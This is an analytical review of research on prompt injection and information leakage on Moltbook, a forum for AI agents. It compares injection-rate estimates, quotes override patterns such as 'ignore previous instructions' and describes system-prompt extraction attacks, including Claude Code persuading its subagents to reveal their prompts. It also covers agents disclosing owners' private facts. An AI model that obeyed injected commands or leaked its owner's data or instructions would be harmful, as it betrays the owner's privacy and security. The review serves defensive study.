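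Careful readers also disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two trained annotators judge each post's topic and harmfulness separately, so a post could be about identity and still count as safe. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the first 100 posts, kappa was 0.82 for topic but only 0.44 for harmfulness. After they discussed the difficult cases and rewrote the guidelines, kappa for harmfulness rose to 0.75, though another team could still reasonably draw the line elsewhere. 10a Labs, which defined manipulation in almost the same words, also found that its reviewers and its classifier disagreed most often about that class. The shared definition includes love-bombing, fear appeals and anti-human rhetoric,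 and a post can contain any of these without telling an agent to do something.

How one classifies these posts affects how one interprets the replies. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that 17.0% of responses to posts they classed as attacks discussed the ideas, while 7.5% warned about the post or reported it. They conclude that agents mistake threats for interesting conversation. This worry is reasonable when the post contains a command, although an agent can discuss a command without obeying it. When the post is a manifesto with no command, discussion is the expected response on a forum. An agent that debates its own freedom has not followed an injected instruction unless it also acts differently, for example by dropping one of its owner's rules.

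High scores also don't show that the manifestos persuaded many agents. "Awakening Code" had a score of 719,000 in a collection that covered only 27,269 agents, and CircuitDreamer's post had shown how a single program could send dozens of votes at once.

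## How often such posts appear

Published estimates of hostile text on Moltbook range from 0.12% of posts and comments to 27.6%, mainly because researchers counted different things. Those who looked for recognisable commands to agents mostly found low rates, such as 2.6% of posts in the forum's first four days and 0.35% over its first eleven weeks. The highest figures also include scams, insults and manipulative rhetoric, which do not always contain instructions to an agent.

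### The published counts

In one of the earliest counts, Riegler and Gautam, of the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that 506 of 19,802 posts (2.6%) from January 28 to 31, 2026, contained embedded instructions meant to manipulate agents. They do not list the patterns they used. Their collection grew into a public dataset that several other teams have analysed. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) flagged 9,247 of the dataset's 2,615,098 posts (0.35%) from January 27 to April 14. They searched titles and text for 11 patterns, including "AI agents reading this", "ignore previous instructions", imitation system tags and the first words of commands to Moltbook's API.

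Zhang, Mei and colleagues used the same archive up to February 5, including its comments. Their detector covered seven kinds of attack and matched 15,915 of 483,065 items, or 3.3%. Keane searched 137,014 posts and comments for keywords in seven categories and counted 13,799 injections, or 10.07%.

Other teams measured harmful content in general. 10a Labs used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from January 28 to February 13. It classed 3,378 (1.48%) as malicious, meaning they contained explicit exploitation such as malware, credential theft or scams. Adding toxic and manipulative posts brought the harmful total to 41,793 (18.28%). Zerhoudi and colleagues applied nearly the same definitions to a larger set of posts and comments and labelled 7.2% malicious and 27.6% unsafe in any way. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) reports "adversarial content" in 12.8% of 370,737 posts, but the details of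 its classifier are given only in a code repository.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found "action-inducing" language in 7,173 of 39,026 posts, or 18.4%. They flagged any post with at least one word or phrase from a list that included "use", "run", "should" and "how to". Friendly advice to back up one's files would count, so the figure does not measure attacks. Its closeness to 10a Labs' 18.28% is a coincidence.

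| Source | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What it counted, and how | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | Jan 28–31 | 19,802 posts | Embedded instructions to agents; patterns not listed | 2.6% |
| Gautam and colleagues | Jan 27–Apr 14 | 2,615,098 posts | Prompt injection; 11 text patterns | 0.35% |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | Jan 28–Feb 5 | 483,065 posts and comments | Seven kinds of attack; text patterns | 3.3% |
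| Keane | From February | 137,014 posts and comments | Injection, including marketing; keywords | 10.07% |
| 10a Labs | Jan 28–Feb 13 | 228,684 posts | Malicious posts; language model and expert review | 1.48% |
| 10a Labs | Jan 28–Feb 13 | 228,684 posts | All harmful posts; language model | 18.28% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Jan 27–Mar 9 | 2,494,810 posts and comments | Malicious items; similarity to labelled examples | 7.2% |
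| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Jan 27–Mar 9 | 2,494,810 posts and comments | All unsafe items; similarity to labelled examples | 27.6% |
| *Behind the Prompt* | Jan 28–Feb 8 | 370,737 posts | "Adversarial content"; automatic classifier | 12.8% |
| Manik and Wang | Not stated | 39,026 posts | Words that suggest an action; word list | 18.4% |

### What counts as an injection

The injection rate in Zhang, Mei and colleagues' data varies by a factor of about 18, depending on what counts as prompt injection. They labelled roughly 589 matches as prompt injection, or 0.12% of everything they collected. Their separate scan for manipulation phrases found 5,105 matches, or 1.1%. They also labelled 61.5% of the attacks, about 9,800 items, as API injection, but Gautam and colleagues count such commands as prompt injection. Adding these items to the 589 gives about 10,400, or 2.1%, which is close to the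 2.6% that Riegler and Gautam found in the first four days.

10a Labs' figure of 1.48% for malicious posts seems to leave out the largest injection campaign the company documented. That campaign consisted of 1,884 posts with imitation system tags on January 31, which would be more than half of the 3,378 posts classed as malicious. But the largest cluster of similar posts in that class holds only 6.13% of it, or about 207 posts. 10a Labs probably classed the campaign as manipulative, unless it removed duplicates before grouping the posts. Counting the campaign as malicious would raise the rate to 2.3%.

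Zerhoudi and colleagues found a rate almost five times as high as 10a Labs did, although the two defined "malicious" in nearly the same way. Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and covered more than three additional weeks, but they also classified items differently. They started with 44,376 posts that people had already labelled and used a model to convert each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Each new item then received the label of the most similar group of examples. A post that warns about a scam can resemble the scam, so this method may give both the same label. 10a Labs had a security specialist review the posts that its model classified as malicious, which should have removed many such errors.

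Scams probably account for much of the 7.2%. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 48% of items on economic topics as malicious, compared with 10% of those on technology. These topic figures may be unreliable, however, because multiplying them by the number of items on each topic gives about 240,000 malicious items in total, a third more than the 179,136 the paper reports.

### What the total includes

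Including comments in the total gives a few very active accounts a large influence on the injection rate. In the nine days that Zhang, Mei and colleagues studied, the ten most active agents wrote 164,648 of the 345,580 comments, or 48%. One of them, WinWard, wrote 31,740. If such accounts post harmless filler, the rate falls even though the number of hostile posts stays the same.

About 19% of the posts in the Observatory Archive are filler from two boards where agents create cryptocurrency tokens by posting short, standardised messages. Even if none of the 9,247 flagged posts were on those boards, leaving the boards out would raise the archive's injection rate only from 0.35% to 0.44%. Token messages therefore explain little of the gap between the archive's rate and the 2.6% rate of the first days.

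Gaps in the samples could matter more. The archive's program downloads the 50 newest Moltbook posts every two minutes, so it can collect at most 36,000 a day. This was enough in March and April, when a typical day had about 20,000 posts. But Gautam and colleagues estimate that they captured fewer than 10% of the posts made during a surge on February 9. 10a Labs' sample of 228,684 posts is also partial, with less than a third of the 717,541 posts that already existed on February 8, according to *Behind the Prompt*.

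Researchers report different totals for posts on Moltbook. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) uses a snapshot with about 7.9 million posts up to February 17, nearly twice the total De Marzo and colleagues recorded through October. Moltbook may have deleted millions of spam posts in between, but the totals could also differ because the teams collected posts differently.

The posts missing from a partial sample of Moltbook probably differ from the collected ones, which would make the sample's rate inaccurate. A program that takes 50 posts at a time misses the most during bursts, and the largest known injection campaign came in bursts. Riegler and Gautam's sample contained 60 posts by thehackerman, one of the two accounts behind that campaign, while 10a Labs found 1,884 posts from the whole campaign. Some may have appeared after Riegler and Gautam stopped collecting,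 since they published on the same day. If their sample had contained the whole campaign, their rate would have been about 11% instead of 2.6%.

### What keyword searches miss and overcount

Most of the injection counts depend on keywords or similar text patterns, which can flag harmless posts and miss hostile ones. One pattern that Gautam and colleagues used is the start of a common command for sending web requests. Attackers use such commands to make agents vote or follow accounts, but ordinary instructions for using Moltbook's API contain them too. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested how many flagged posts are real injections or how many injections the patterns miss.

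When injections are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose 300 of 100,000 posts are injections, and a search finds all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless posts. It would flag 1,297 posts, 997 of them harmless. The apparent rate would be 1.3%, more than four times the true rate of 0.3%.

The share of posts that match also depends on the length of the pattern list. *Moltbook*, a web page by the small research project Failure-First, describes a first search that used seven classes of pattern and matched 8.4% of 664 posts. The project then collected 833 more posts and expanded the list to 32 classes, which matched 24.8% of the combined set. The added posts may have differed from the earlier ones, so the longer list might not explain the whole increase.

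Failure-First also had a language model classify 150 posts. Where the patterns had found something, the model's labels were never exactly the same, and in 41% of cases the two sets had no labels in common. The patterns found nothing in the most popular post, by an account called Shellraiser, while the model found seven kinds of attack. The project concludes that patterns detect the form of an attack and language models detect the intent. But its comparison does not establish which method was right, and either could be overcounting. The model found 14 kinds of attack in a post framed as creative writing advice, and every post from the automation board counted as a match.

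### Errors in Keane's figures

Keane gives an injection rate of 18.85% for an initial collection of 47,735 items, but the 4,209 injections found there are only 8.8% of that total. Dividing by the number of posts alone or comments alone does not give 18.85% either. The 10.07% rate for the full collection is correct, since it contains 13,799 injections in 137,014 items.

The error undermines one of the study's main findings. Keane reports that the rate fell from 18.85% to 10.07% and attributes the fall to one account, moltshellbroker, which was unusually active during the first collection. With the corrected figure, the rate rose slightly. Keane also says the account's share of injections fell from 27% in the first collection to 3.1% in the full one. But the full collection expanded on the first, so the share should be at least 8.2%, because the first collection already counted 1,137 injections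 from this account.

Keane's broader warning about busy accounts still holds. Without moltshellbroker's injections, the rate in the first collection would have been 6.6%, so this one account raised it by about a third. The 10.07% also includes marketing, so it is not a good estimate of how many posts contain commands to agents.

### A few accounts, much of the volume

A single operator could quickly change what agents encountered. On January 31, the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 7,179 posts, and 10a Labs suspects that the same person ran both. The first campaign repeated a slogan that offered "Karma for Karma" and ended with "No more humans". It began with one test post early in the morning, followed by 199 posts in one minute at 15:49 UTC and 4,999 in one minute at 16:06. A final 96 posts in the evening brought the campaign's total to 5,295.

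The injection campaign began at 16:33 and produced 1,018 of its 1,884 posts within one minute. The rest came in four smaller bursts, the last at 20:08. All of this happened before Moltbook introduced its test for excluding humans. According to 10a Labs, the posts in the two campaigns contained hostility, manipulative rhetoric or deceptive requests for engagement. If it classed them all as harmful, they make up 17% of its harmful posts, and without them the harmful share of all posts would fall from 18.28% to 15.6%.

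Because agents do not read posts at random, the average rate is a poor guide to how many flagged posts a particular agent sees. At the archive's rate of 0.35%, an agent that read 20 random posts every half hour would see three or four flagged posts a day. An agent that requested the newest posts just after the burst at 16:33 could have received a page full of copies of the same injection, while one that read a list of popular posts might have seen none.

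Some of the most striking figures on concentration come from very small samples. Riegler and Gautam attribute 61% of API injections in comments (17 of 28 comments) and 86% of manipulative content (18 of 21 pattern matches) to the account named after Adolf Hitler. The figures show that the account was unusually aggressive in those first days, but not that it produced most of the manipulation on Moltbook.

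In larger samples, a few accounts also produce a large share of the content, though mostly for broader kinds of content. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten of 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of all unsafe items. The most prolific wrote 22,447, and its comments were nearly identical. Zhang, Mei and colleagues scanned for leaked keys, addresses and instructions, and found that one account produced 8,118 of the 25,376 matches.

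Many accounts matched by the injection keywords also had only a few matching posts each. The 9,247 flagged posts in the archive came from 1,746 accounts, an average of 5.3 each. Zhang, Mei and colleagues traced their 5,105 manipulation phrases to 1,605 accounts, an average of 3.2 each. Some of these accounts may have attacked only occasionally, and others may have been quoting an injection or warning about one.

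Counting accounts can also make injection activity look less concentrated than it is, because one person may run many of them. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found an identical token-creation message posted 2,411 times under 136 names, and the operator of an injection campaign could spread it over many accounts in the same way.

Gautam and colleagues also rate 38,029 agents as "high-risk", about 30% of those they scored, but only about 1% of all posting agents had a post flagged for injection. The risk score combines injections with repeated posts, cryptocurrency promotion and other habits, and the team chose the thresholds by looking at how the scores were distributed.

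A few popular posts can distort averages too. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that attack posts had a mean score of 309.3, about six times that of normal posts. The four highest-scoring posts, all manifestos that they classed as social engineering, totaled 2.77 million points. Even if the average covers all 15,915 attack matches, these four posts account for more than half of the total score. The average is therefore a poor measure of the attention a typical injection received.

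### Later months and other forums

The share of injections probably fell after the first days. Riegler and Gautam's 506 posts came from a period that the archive also covers. If the archive's patterns flagged the same posts, the rate for all the other posts would be 0.34%. Part of the fall could be due to different search patterns, which can't be compared because Riegler and Gautam did not publish theirs. Other evidence also suggests a fall. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* describes an early period dominated by experiments and manipulation, followed by more spam and cryptocurrency posts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that attacks peaked at 20% of content on the second day and soon settled at around 4%, though the forum was so small on the second day that a few posts could have had a large effect.

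Nobody appears to have published a count of injections after Meta bought Moltbook on March 10. The archive runs five weeks past the purchase, but Gautam and colleagues give only one injection total for the whole archive. They saw no sudden change in the number of posts around the purchase, which does not rule out a change in what the posts contained. Their files are sorted by date, so other researchers could count the flagged posts before and after the purchase.

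*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) covers 202,213 posts from April 19 to May 3 but does not count injections. Posting remained highly concentrated, with the most active tenth of authors writing 78.1% of the posts. One account wrote 6,384 posts, an average of one every 3.4 minutes. If all of them had been injections, they alone would have put the rate above 3%. Because a single account could have changed the rate this much, a rate from February is a poor guide to later months. The latest published injection count ends on April 14, although agents were still posting in October.

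Only Keane has counted such posts on other agent forums. The same keyword method flagged 0.5% of about 10,000 items on Clawk and 2.51% of about 5,000 on 4claw. Keane attributes the lower rates mainly to platform design, and argues that Clawk's structured tool calls make it more resistant than an open forum like Moltbook. The evidence for this is thin. The percentages represent only about 50 and 125 items, fewer in total than moltshellbroker alone posted on Moltbook. Clawk and 4claw may also have attracted less attention from attackers, and Keane gives no dates for either sample.

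## How agents' hidden instructions get out

An agent that ignores every command in a hostile post can still harm its owner by revealing its hidden instructions in a reply. These may include private facts and access keys, and on a public forum anyone can read the reply, not just the account that asked. In controlled tests, most language models have revealed a secret to a persistent attacker. It is much less clear how many real prompts have leaked on Moltbook, because the main count includes every post that mentions a configuration file, even if it reveals nothing from one.

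### What a leak can give away

A system prompt often contains sensitive information as well as a role and rules of conduct. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a nonprofit foundation for software security, warns that developers sometimes include passwords, API keys or database details, which an attacker could use immediately. Other prompts contain business rules, such as a bank's daily transfer limit, or describe what administrators can do that ordinary users can't. An attacker can use these details to choose what to target, though they don't give access to any accounts.

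A leaked prompt can also help with a later attack on the same model. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that offers more detailed answers in an "educational context". An attacker who has read that exception can write a request that seems to qualify for it.

An OpenClaw agent's prompt also describes its owner. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, this description includes the owner's preferences, relationships and current projects. By default, OpenClaw allows up to 60,000 characters (roughly 10,000 English words) of configuration files in the context. The context may also contain the agent's Moltbook key if the agent registered itself.

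This material can get out even when no one asks for it or injects a command. An agent may disclose it while writing about its work or, as *Got a Secret?* (2026) found, after other agents in a thread have shared personal details. The owner's settings can also expose it. OpenClaw's security guidance warns that switching on diagnostic output in a group chat can show everyone there tool results and other data the model has seen.

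### Copies, paraphrases and mentions

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) counts three kinds of output as leakage: exact copies of the protected instructions, copies with small changes, and paraphrases. An attacker may also piece the instructions together from several replies.

Suppose an agent's USER.md contains the line "Keep Thursday afternoons free for Maria's physiotherapy." A reply that repeats the line is a verbatim leak. A reply saying that the agent's owner has medical appointments on Thursdays is a paraphrase, and it reveals much the same private fact. If the agent writes only that it has a USER.md file, it has mentioned its instructions without leaking their contents.

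How much harm a paraphrase does depends on the secret. An API key with one wrong character is useless, so a thief needs an exact copy, but revealing a health problem or a business rule is just as damaging when it is paraphrased. Researchers therefore need different measures of leakage for different secrets, and some common ones work badly.

Measures of shared wording can rate an inaccurate reconstruction of a hidden prompt above an accurate one. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to open a user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that told the agent to refuse all three tasks scored 84% on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share, while an accurate paraphrase scored 27%.

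Li and colleagues prefer to compare the meaning of whole texts and to count how many of the original's important terms an attack recovers. These measures also have a weakness, because the term count does not fall when an attack invents content. In one test on a warehouse's stock-control chatbot, the reconstructed prompt contained all the important terms and scored 85% for similarity of meaning. It correctly named three tools and included the rule for what to do when stock fell below ten units, but it also added responsibilities that the original never mentioned, such as regulatory compliance.

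### Possible leaks on Moltbook

Zhang, Mei and colleagues searched nine days of Moltbook posts and comments for text that looked like private information. The table shows the six categories that could indicate a leak. An environment variable is a setting, sometimes a password or key, that a computer passes to its programs.

| What the search looked for | Matches | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt references | 6,128 | 2,119 |
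| Environment variables | 5,818 | 728 |
| IP addresses | 3,521 | 193 |
| Internal web addresses | 3,109 | 282 |
| File paths | 1,036 | 397 |
| API-key patterns | 572 | 101 |

The paper's total of 25,376 matches also includes manipulation phrases and hidden instructions, which would be attempted attacks rather than leaks.

The system-prompt matches make up about 1.3% of the posts and comments and come from nearly 8% of the agents. Zhang, Mei and colleagues take this to suggest widespread leakage. But their search counted any mention of SOUL.md as a match, and agents have many harmless reasons to mention it. They may be discussing how to write a good persona file or warning others not to share theirs. The forum's lobster religion also teaches that backups of SOUL.md let an agent's memory survive. Repetition could also inflate the count, since 51.2% of comments in the collection were exact duplicates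 of templates.

The figure of 6,128 is therefore an upper bound only on the leaks this search could detect, and the true number of those could be far lower. The search could miss other leaks, such as a comment about an owner's Thursday appointments, which would probably contain none of the search terms.

The 572 key matches are also an upper bound. At least one string had the format of a key for Anthropic's models, but a string in the right format can still be a placeholder from a set of instructions, made up, or an old key. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched a larger collection and found patterns for cloud-service keys, login tokens and passwords, but they note that such keys have often expired or been revoked. A real key that has expired can no longer be used, but if it appears in a post, an agent or a person has still published a secret.

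The search also can't distinguish leaks that other agents obtained by asking from those that agents volunteered, because Zhang, Mei and colleagues report posts and comments together and do not link a match to what came before it. An agent that quotes its instructions in a comment may be answering a question, obeying an injected command or introducing itself. The difference matters to an owner because a rule against answering questions about the prompt might stop an agent from leaking it when asked, but would do little about an agent that reveals the same facts in an anecdote.

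Even someone who read the threads closely could not tell whether a quoted prompt matched the files on the owner's computer, or whether the owner minded the agent posting it. The owner's view matters because an agent that publishes its persona with permission has not leaked it.

The most prolific account, EmpusaAI, produced 8,118 matches, all of them environment variables, IP addresses or internal web addresses rather than system-prompt references. They account for 65% of the matches in those three categories. Zhang, Mei and colleagues suspect that some operators use automated tools to extract such information from other agents. But the search counted what EmpusaAI itself posted, so the matches could equally be its own technical logs. The paper also attributes most of the leaks to a small number of operators. Its two examples, EmpusaAI and a group of accounts called FloClaw, produced 38% of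 all matches.

### A test of 363 models

In a controlled test, researchers write the hidden prompt themselves, so they can check whether a reply reveals it. The largest such test is Nevan, which Serpa and colleagues published in November 2026. It covered all 363 text models that the online service OpenRouter offered on October 6, excluding duplicates and unsuitable versions.

Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. A human researcher steered the attacker, an AI agent that ran the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in a program called OpenCode. The agent messaged each model as an ordinary user would. A separate program checked the replies and counted a success only if the exact code appeared. This program also hid the code from the attacker so that it couldn't learn the code from one model and use it on the next.

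The attacker obtained the code from 296 models, or 82%. It failed with 50, and another 17 could not be tested, some because they did not produce text. Most successful conversations needed only one message. Requests the researchers specified in advance obtained the code from 234 models, and the agent obtained it from 59 more while working alone for about five and a half hours.

Most of the newest leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7, were among the 50 that did not reveal the code. About 2,700 further conversations with this group, in which a person steered the attacking agent, produced one more leak. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 all revealed the code, as did DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that ran the attacking agent. However, the original GPT-5, which is older than GPT-5.4, did not reveal it.

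The 82% is the share of models that failed at least once, not the chance that a model will fail in a given conversation. It is also a poor guide to the share of agents at risk on Moltbook, because a rarely used role-play model in OpenRouter's catalogue counts as much as one with millions of users, and nobody has published a reliable list of the models behind Moltbook's agents.

Serpa and colleagues counted a leak only if the model revealed the exact code. This made the results easy to check but excluded partial and paraphrased leaks, including a partial leak from one of Xiaomi's MiMo models. The researchers also caution that a model that did not reveal the code might do so under methods they did not try.

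The Nevan test's conditions differed from Moltbook's in ways that could make leaks more or less likely there. The code had no meaning, and a model might protect a bank password or a medical record more carefully. But the system prompt included an explicit order to protect the code, while an owner's USER.md may contain no such order. The attacker also wrote as the user, while a post reaches an agent as tool output. Models often confuse the two, however. The test did not include posts, memories or groups of agents.

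### When one agent questions another

Zheng and colleagues got one agent to obtain other agents' instructions. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its system prompt, and it immediately gave them a text of 6,973 tokens. Its subagents, the helper agents it assigns parts of a job to, refused the same request at first. When the researchers told Claude Code to try persuasion, it got the subagents to disclose their prompts too. The agents all belonged to one system and were working for one user, so they had more reason to cooperate than unrelated agents on a forum do.

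The team then built an attacking agent that chooses its next approach based on what has worked so far, and tested it on 41 commercial models. They report a success rate of 100%, against 82% in the Nevan test, but the two figures measure different things. For most of the models, the researchers did not know the real prompt, so they compared each model's answers with each other, using a similarity score on which 1 means two texts have the same meaning. They counted an extraction as successful if the answers to repeated and to different requests had an average similarity of at least 0.7.

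Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this method measures whether a model's answers agree, not whether they are true. A model that invents the same description every time would pass. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one. The researchers also reached the models through an interface for programmers, who normally write the system prompt themselves, so some models may have had little or no hidden prompt to reveal and may have been describing habits learned in training.

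The agent extracted less than "100%" suggests. Only one model, Grok, gave verbatim text. For 29% of the models, the agent got a detailed paraphrase with specific rules. For the remaining 68%, it got little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest.

The answers the researchers could check were often accurate. The text from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt its developer, xAI, had published. The text from one Claude Code subagent had a similarity of 0.94 to a version outsiders had recovered from the software's code. In a separate test with known prompts and no defences, four leading models averaged 0.72.

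A score such as 0.72 can overstate how much of a prompt an attack recovered. Li and colleagues used a similar measure on agents and found that attacks that recovered none of a prompt's important terms still scored between 53% and 74%. This may be because any two texts about an AI assistant's duties are likely to have something in common.

### Extraction from agents that act

Extraction is harder when an attacker can see only what an agent does. Li and colleagues tested six agents that operate phones, web browsers and desktop computers, all running GPT-4o. They put requests for the agents' instructions in the visible text of web pages, and the agents could disclose them only through actions, such as typing into a page. This setup resembles Moltbook more than a private chat does, because the agent reads a stranger's text during a task and responds in public.

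Five existing attack methods recovered almost none of the important terms from most of the agents. A new method by Li and colleagues scored between 78% and 87% for similarity of meaning, but it recovered anywhere from 4% to 77% of the important terms, depending on the agent. The lowest result was for SeeAct, a web agent with very long tool descriptions. In a preliminary test on chatbots, results also worsened as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. An OpenClaw prompt can be longer still, which might make it hard to reconstruct in full, but someone who wants a single fact about the owner doesn't need the whole prompt.

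Li and colleagues also tested whether a copy built from the extracted prompt would behave like the original. For the agents, only the new method produced copies that often chose the same actions as the original. They also tested whether the extracted prompt would help with a later injection. Against the chatbot version of GPT-4o, an injected command succeeded in 13% of 150 cases without an extracted prompt and in 77% with one.

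That increase probably overstates the value of the stolen information. The command that included the extracted prompt was also worded differently from the one without it, and the wording alone could have made it more effective. The weakest extraction method supports this suspicion, since it recovered only 0.3% of the prompts' important terms, yet adding its output still raised the success rate to 41%. A fairer comparison would keep the wording the same and replace the extracted prompt with unrelated text. These rates also may not apply to the newest models, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and revealed the code in the Nevan test.

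### Should a system prompt be secret?

Many security specialists think developers should assume their system prompts will become public. OWASP advises against treating a prompt as a secret or relying on it as a security control, and sees these mistakes, rather than the disclosure itself, as the real problem. For example, a developer should keep a database password out of the prompt, because a leak could let a stranger in. A bank should enforce a transfer limit in ordinary software, so that a customer who learns the rule still can't exceed it. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a model's rules from its responses, without seeing the prompt.

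Under this approach, a leak should do little harm. xAI was able to publish Grok's prompt, and Serpa and colleagues, based on their test, also advise developers to leave out anything they would not want the public to read. Filters and refusal rules may still make extraction harder, but an owner's safety would not depend on them.

OpenClaw's guidance is to keep secrets out of prompts and store them in settings on the host computer. This works well for keys because the surrounding program can add the key when the model requests a tool. The model never needs to see the key, so it can't repeat it.

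Personal information is harder to leave out because the model needs it to do its job. An agent can't keep Thursday afternoons free unless that request is in its context. OpenClaw advises writing facts about the owner in USER.md as directives, so the same sentence can be both an instruction and a private fact. Nayan and colleagues treat extracting a system prompt and leaking personal data as different goals for an attacker, but one reply from an OpenClaw agent can achieve both.

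Owners may not know everything their agent's prompt contains. By default, a scheduled process that OpenClaw calls "dreaming" selects material from the agent's daily notes and adds it to MEMORY.md. The process keeps a diary for the owner to review, but the owner doesn't have to approve each addition. The prompt could therefore contain sensitive facts months later, even if the owner wrote nothing sensitive during setup.

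OWASP's point about guessing is also weaker for personal facts. A stranger might infer a chatbot's refusal rules from a few refusals but couldn't learn the name of the owner's doctor that way, so a leaked prompt containing that name would give the stranger new information.

OpenClaw's developers have recognised that memories aren't suitable for every audience. An early-2026 version of their documentation, *Memory*, says to load MEMORY.md only in the owner's main private session and never in group chats. This rule offers little protection on Moltbook, because the heartbeat normally runs in that main session.

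Treating prompts as public therefore makes the most sense for a company's chatbot, whose developer can move every key and access rule into other software. It makes less sense for a personal agent, which is useful largely because it knows its owner. But the agent doesn't need everything it knows about its owner for every task. It can discuss philosophy on a forum without its owner's calendar, and it can't reveal a memory that isn't in its context unless it looks that memory up.

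## Disclosure that spreads by example

An agent may also reveal private facts because the agents around it are doing so. On a simulated forum, 12.8% of replies that followed a leaking reply also leaked, compared with 1.6% of replies that followed one that didn't. The agents may have copied one another, but some boards invite personal stories and others don't, and that could explain much of the difference.

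### A forum with known secrets

Aman Priyanshu, Supriti Vijay and Esha Pahwa built this forum for *Got a Secret?*, which they published in May 2026. As in the Nevan test, the researchers wrote the private information themselves, so they could check whether a message revealed it.

The team started with 6,105 early Moltbook posts and kept the 2,533 in which an agent introduced itself. They based one simulated agent on each post. GPT-5 mini then generated a human user for every agent, with about 97 personal facts on subjects such as health, debts, legal problems and work. Each agent's system prompt contained this profile, a persona and the contents of a MEMORY.md file.

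The free run lasted 25 simulated days. About a fifth of the agents were active each day, so each had around five turns. They ran on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano, and could browse 124 boards, post, reply, vote and update their memories. They wrote 111,209 messages (29,945 posts and 81,264 replies), and about 2,500 of them (2.2%) contained leaks, although the researchers had planted no attacks. In one thread, agents replied to a neutral opening post with a name, an age, an employer and health details. Other agents then added family history that nobody had asked for.

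The agents may have been more willing than most to talk about their users, since all of them came from introduction posts. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 34.6% of agents on the real forum had revealed sensitive information about their owners.

The simulated leaks most often concerned users' general identity (1,496 messages), employment (921) and schedules (812). The study did not measure whether agents revealed their own rules, and an agent that mentions its user's job might still refuse to quote its instructions.

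### What counted as a leak

GPT-5 nano, one of the models that ran the agents, was also the judge. It read each message alongside the author's profile and marked which of ten subjects the message revealed. According to the *Got a Secret?* project page, a message counted only if it stated a fact in full, which would exclude hints.

The judge did not see the thread or the board, so it counted a user's job title the same way in an introduction as in a discussion of software. Yet the study defines a privacy violation as disclosure in the wrong setting. Priyanshu and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for reasons like this.

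False alarms could also inflate the count, as they can in keyword searches. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless messages, it would produce about 1,100 false leaks, more than 40% of the reported total. The paper does not give an error rate. It also describes the method for the free run once as a model's judgement and once as a search for text patterns prepared for each profile.

### Does one leak cause the next?

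Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that leakage is socially contagious. In their abstract and results, they report that it increases eightfold after a leaking reply, which matches 12.8% divided by 1.6%. In their introduction, they give the increase as 5.1 times without explaining the figure. Dividing 12.8% by the overall rate of 1.8% gives about seven, so that comparison doesn't account for it either.

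Their explanation draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether sharing information is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting. For example, patients tell their doctors things they would not want an employer to hear. If several agents in a thread have described their users' health, the next agent may treat such details as normal there.

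Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2012), in *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose*, found that survey respondents were more willing to reveal sensitive information when they learned that earlier respondents had done so. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes conforming to be accepted by a group from conforming because the others may know more. An agent on a forum may be doing neither, since another personal detail is a likely continuation when a model's context already contains several.

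However, two replies can leak for the same reason without either affecting the other. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, gives the example of two students who move to a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the gym and the grocery store. Both gain weight, and an observer might think one influenced the other. Similar people also tend to become friends. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that researchers who only observe a network can't separate these explanations from influence without strong assumptions.

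Differences between the boards on the simulated forum could also explain why leaks tend to follow leaks. Leak rates ranged from under 2% on boards about memory and agent tools to over 16% on the board for introductions. Suppose that agents never influenced each other, that 9% of replies were on boards where 16% of replies leak, and that the rest were on boards where 0.4% leak. A leaking reply would then usually come from one of the leaky boards, and so would the reply after it. The leak rate would be 12.9% after a leaking reply and 1.6% after a clean one, almost exactly what Priyanshu and colleagues found.

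The real boards were probably less sharply divided, so this example doesn't rule out influence, but it does show that the eightfold difference is weak evidence for it. A better test would compare replies on the same board, which Ogburn considers a good remedy when researchers know which communities matter. Even on one board, agents may be asked about users' lives in one thread and about code in the next. The researchers would also need to exclude cases in which the same agent wrote both replies.

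Copying the previous reply would also explain only a small part of the leakage. If replies that followed a leak had leaked at the same 1.6% rate as the others, the overall rate would have been 1.6% instead of 1.8%, about a ninth lower. On these figures, roughly seven in eight leaking replies followed one that had not leaked. An agent could still have been copying the opening post or something it had read on another board.

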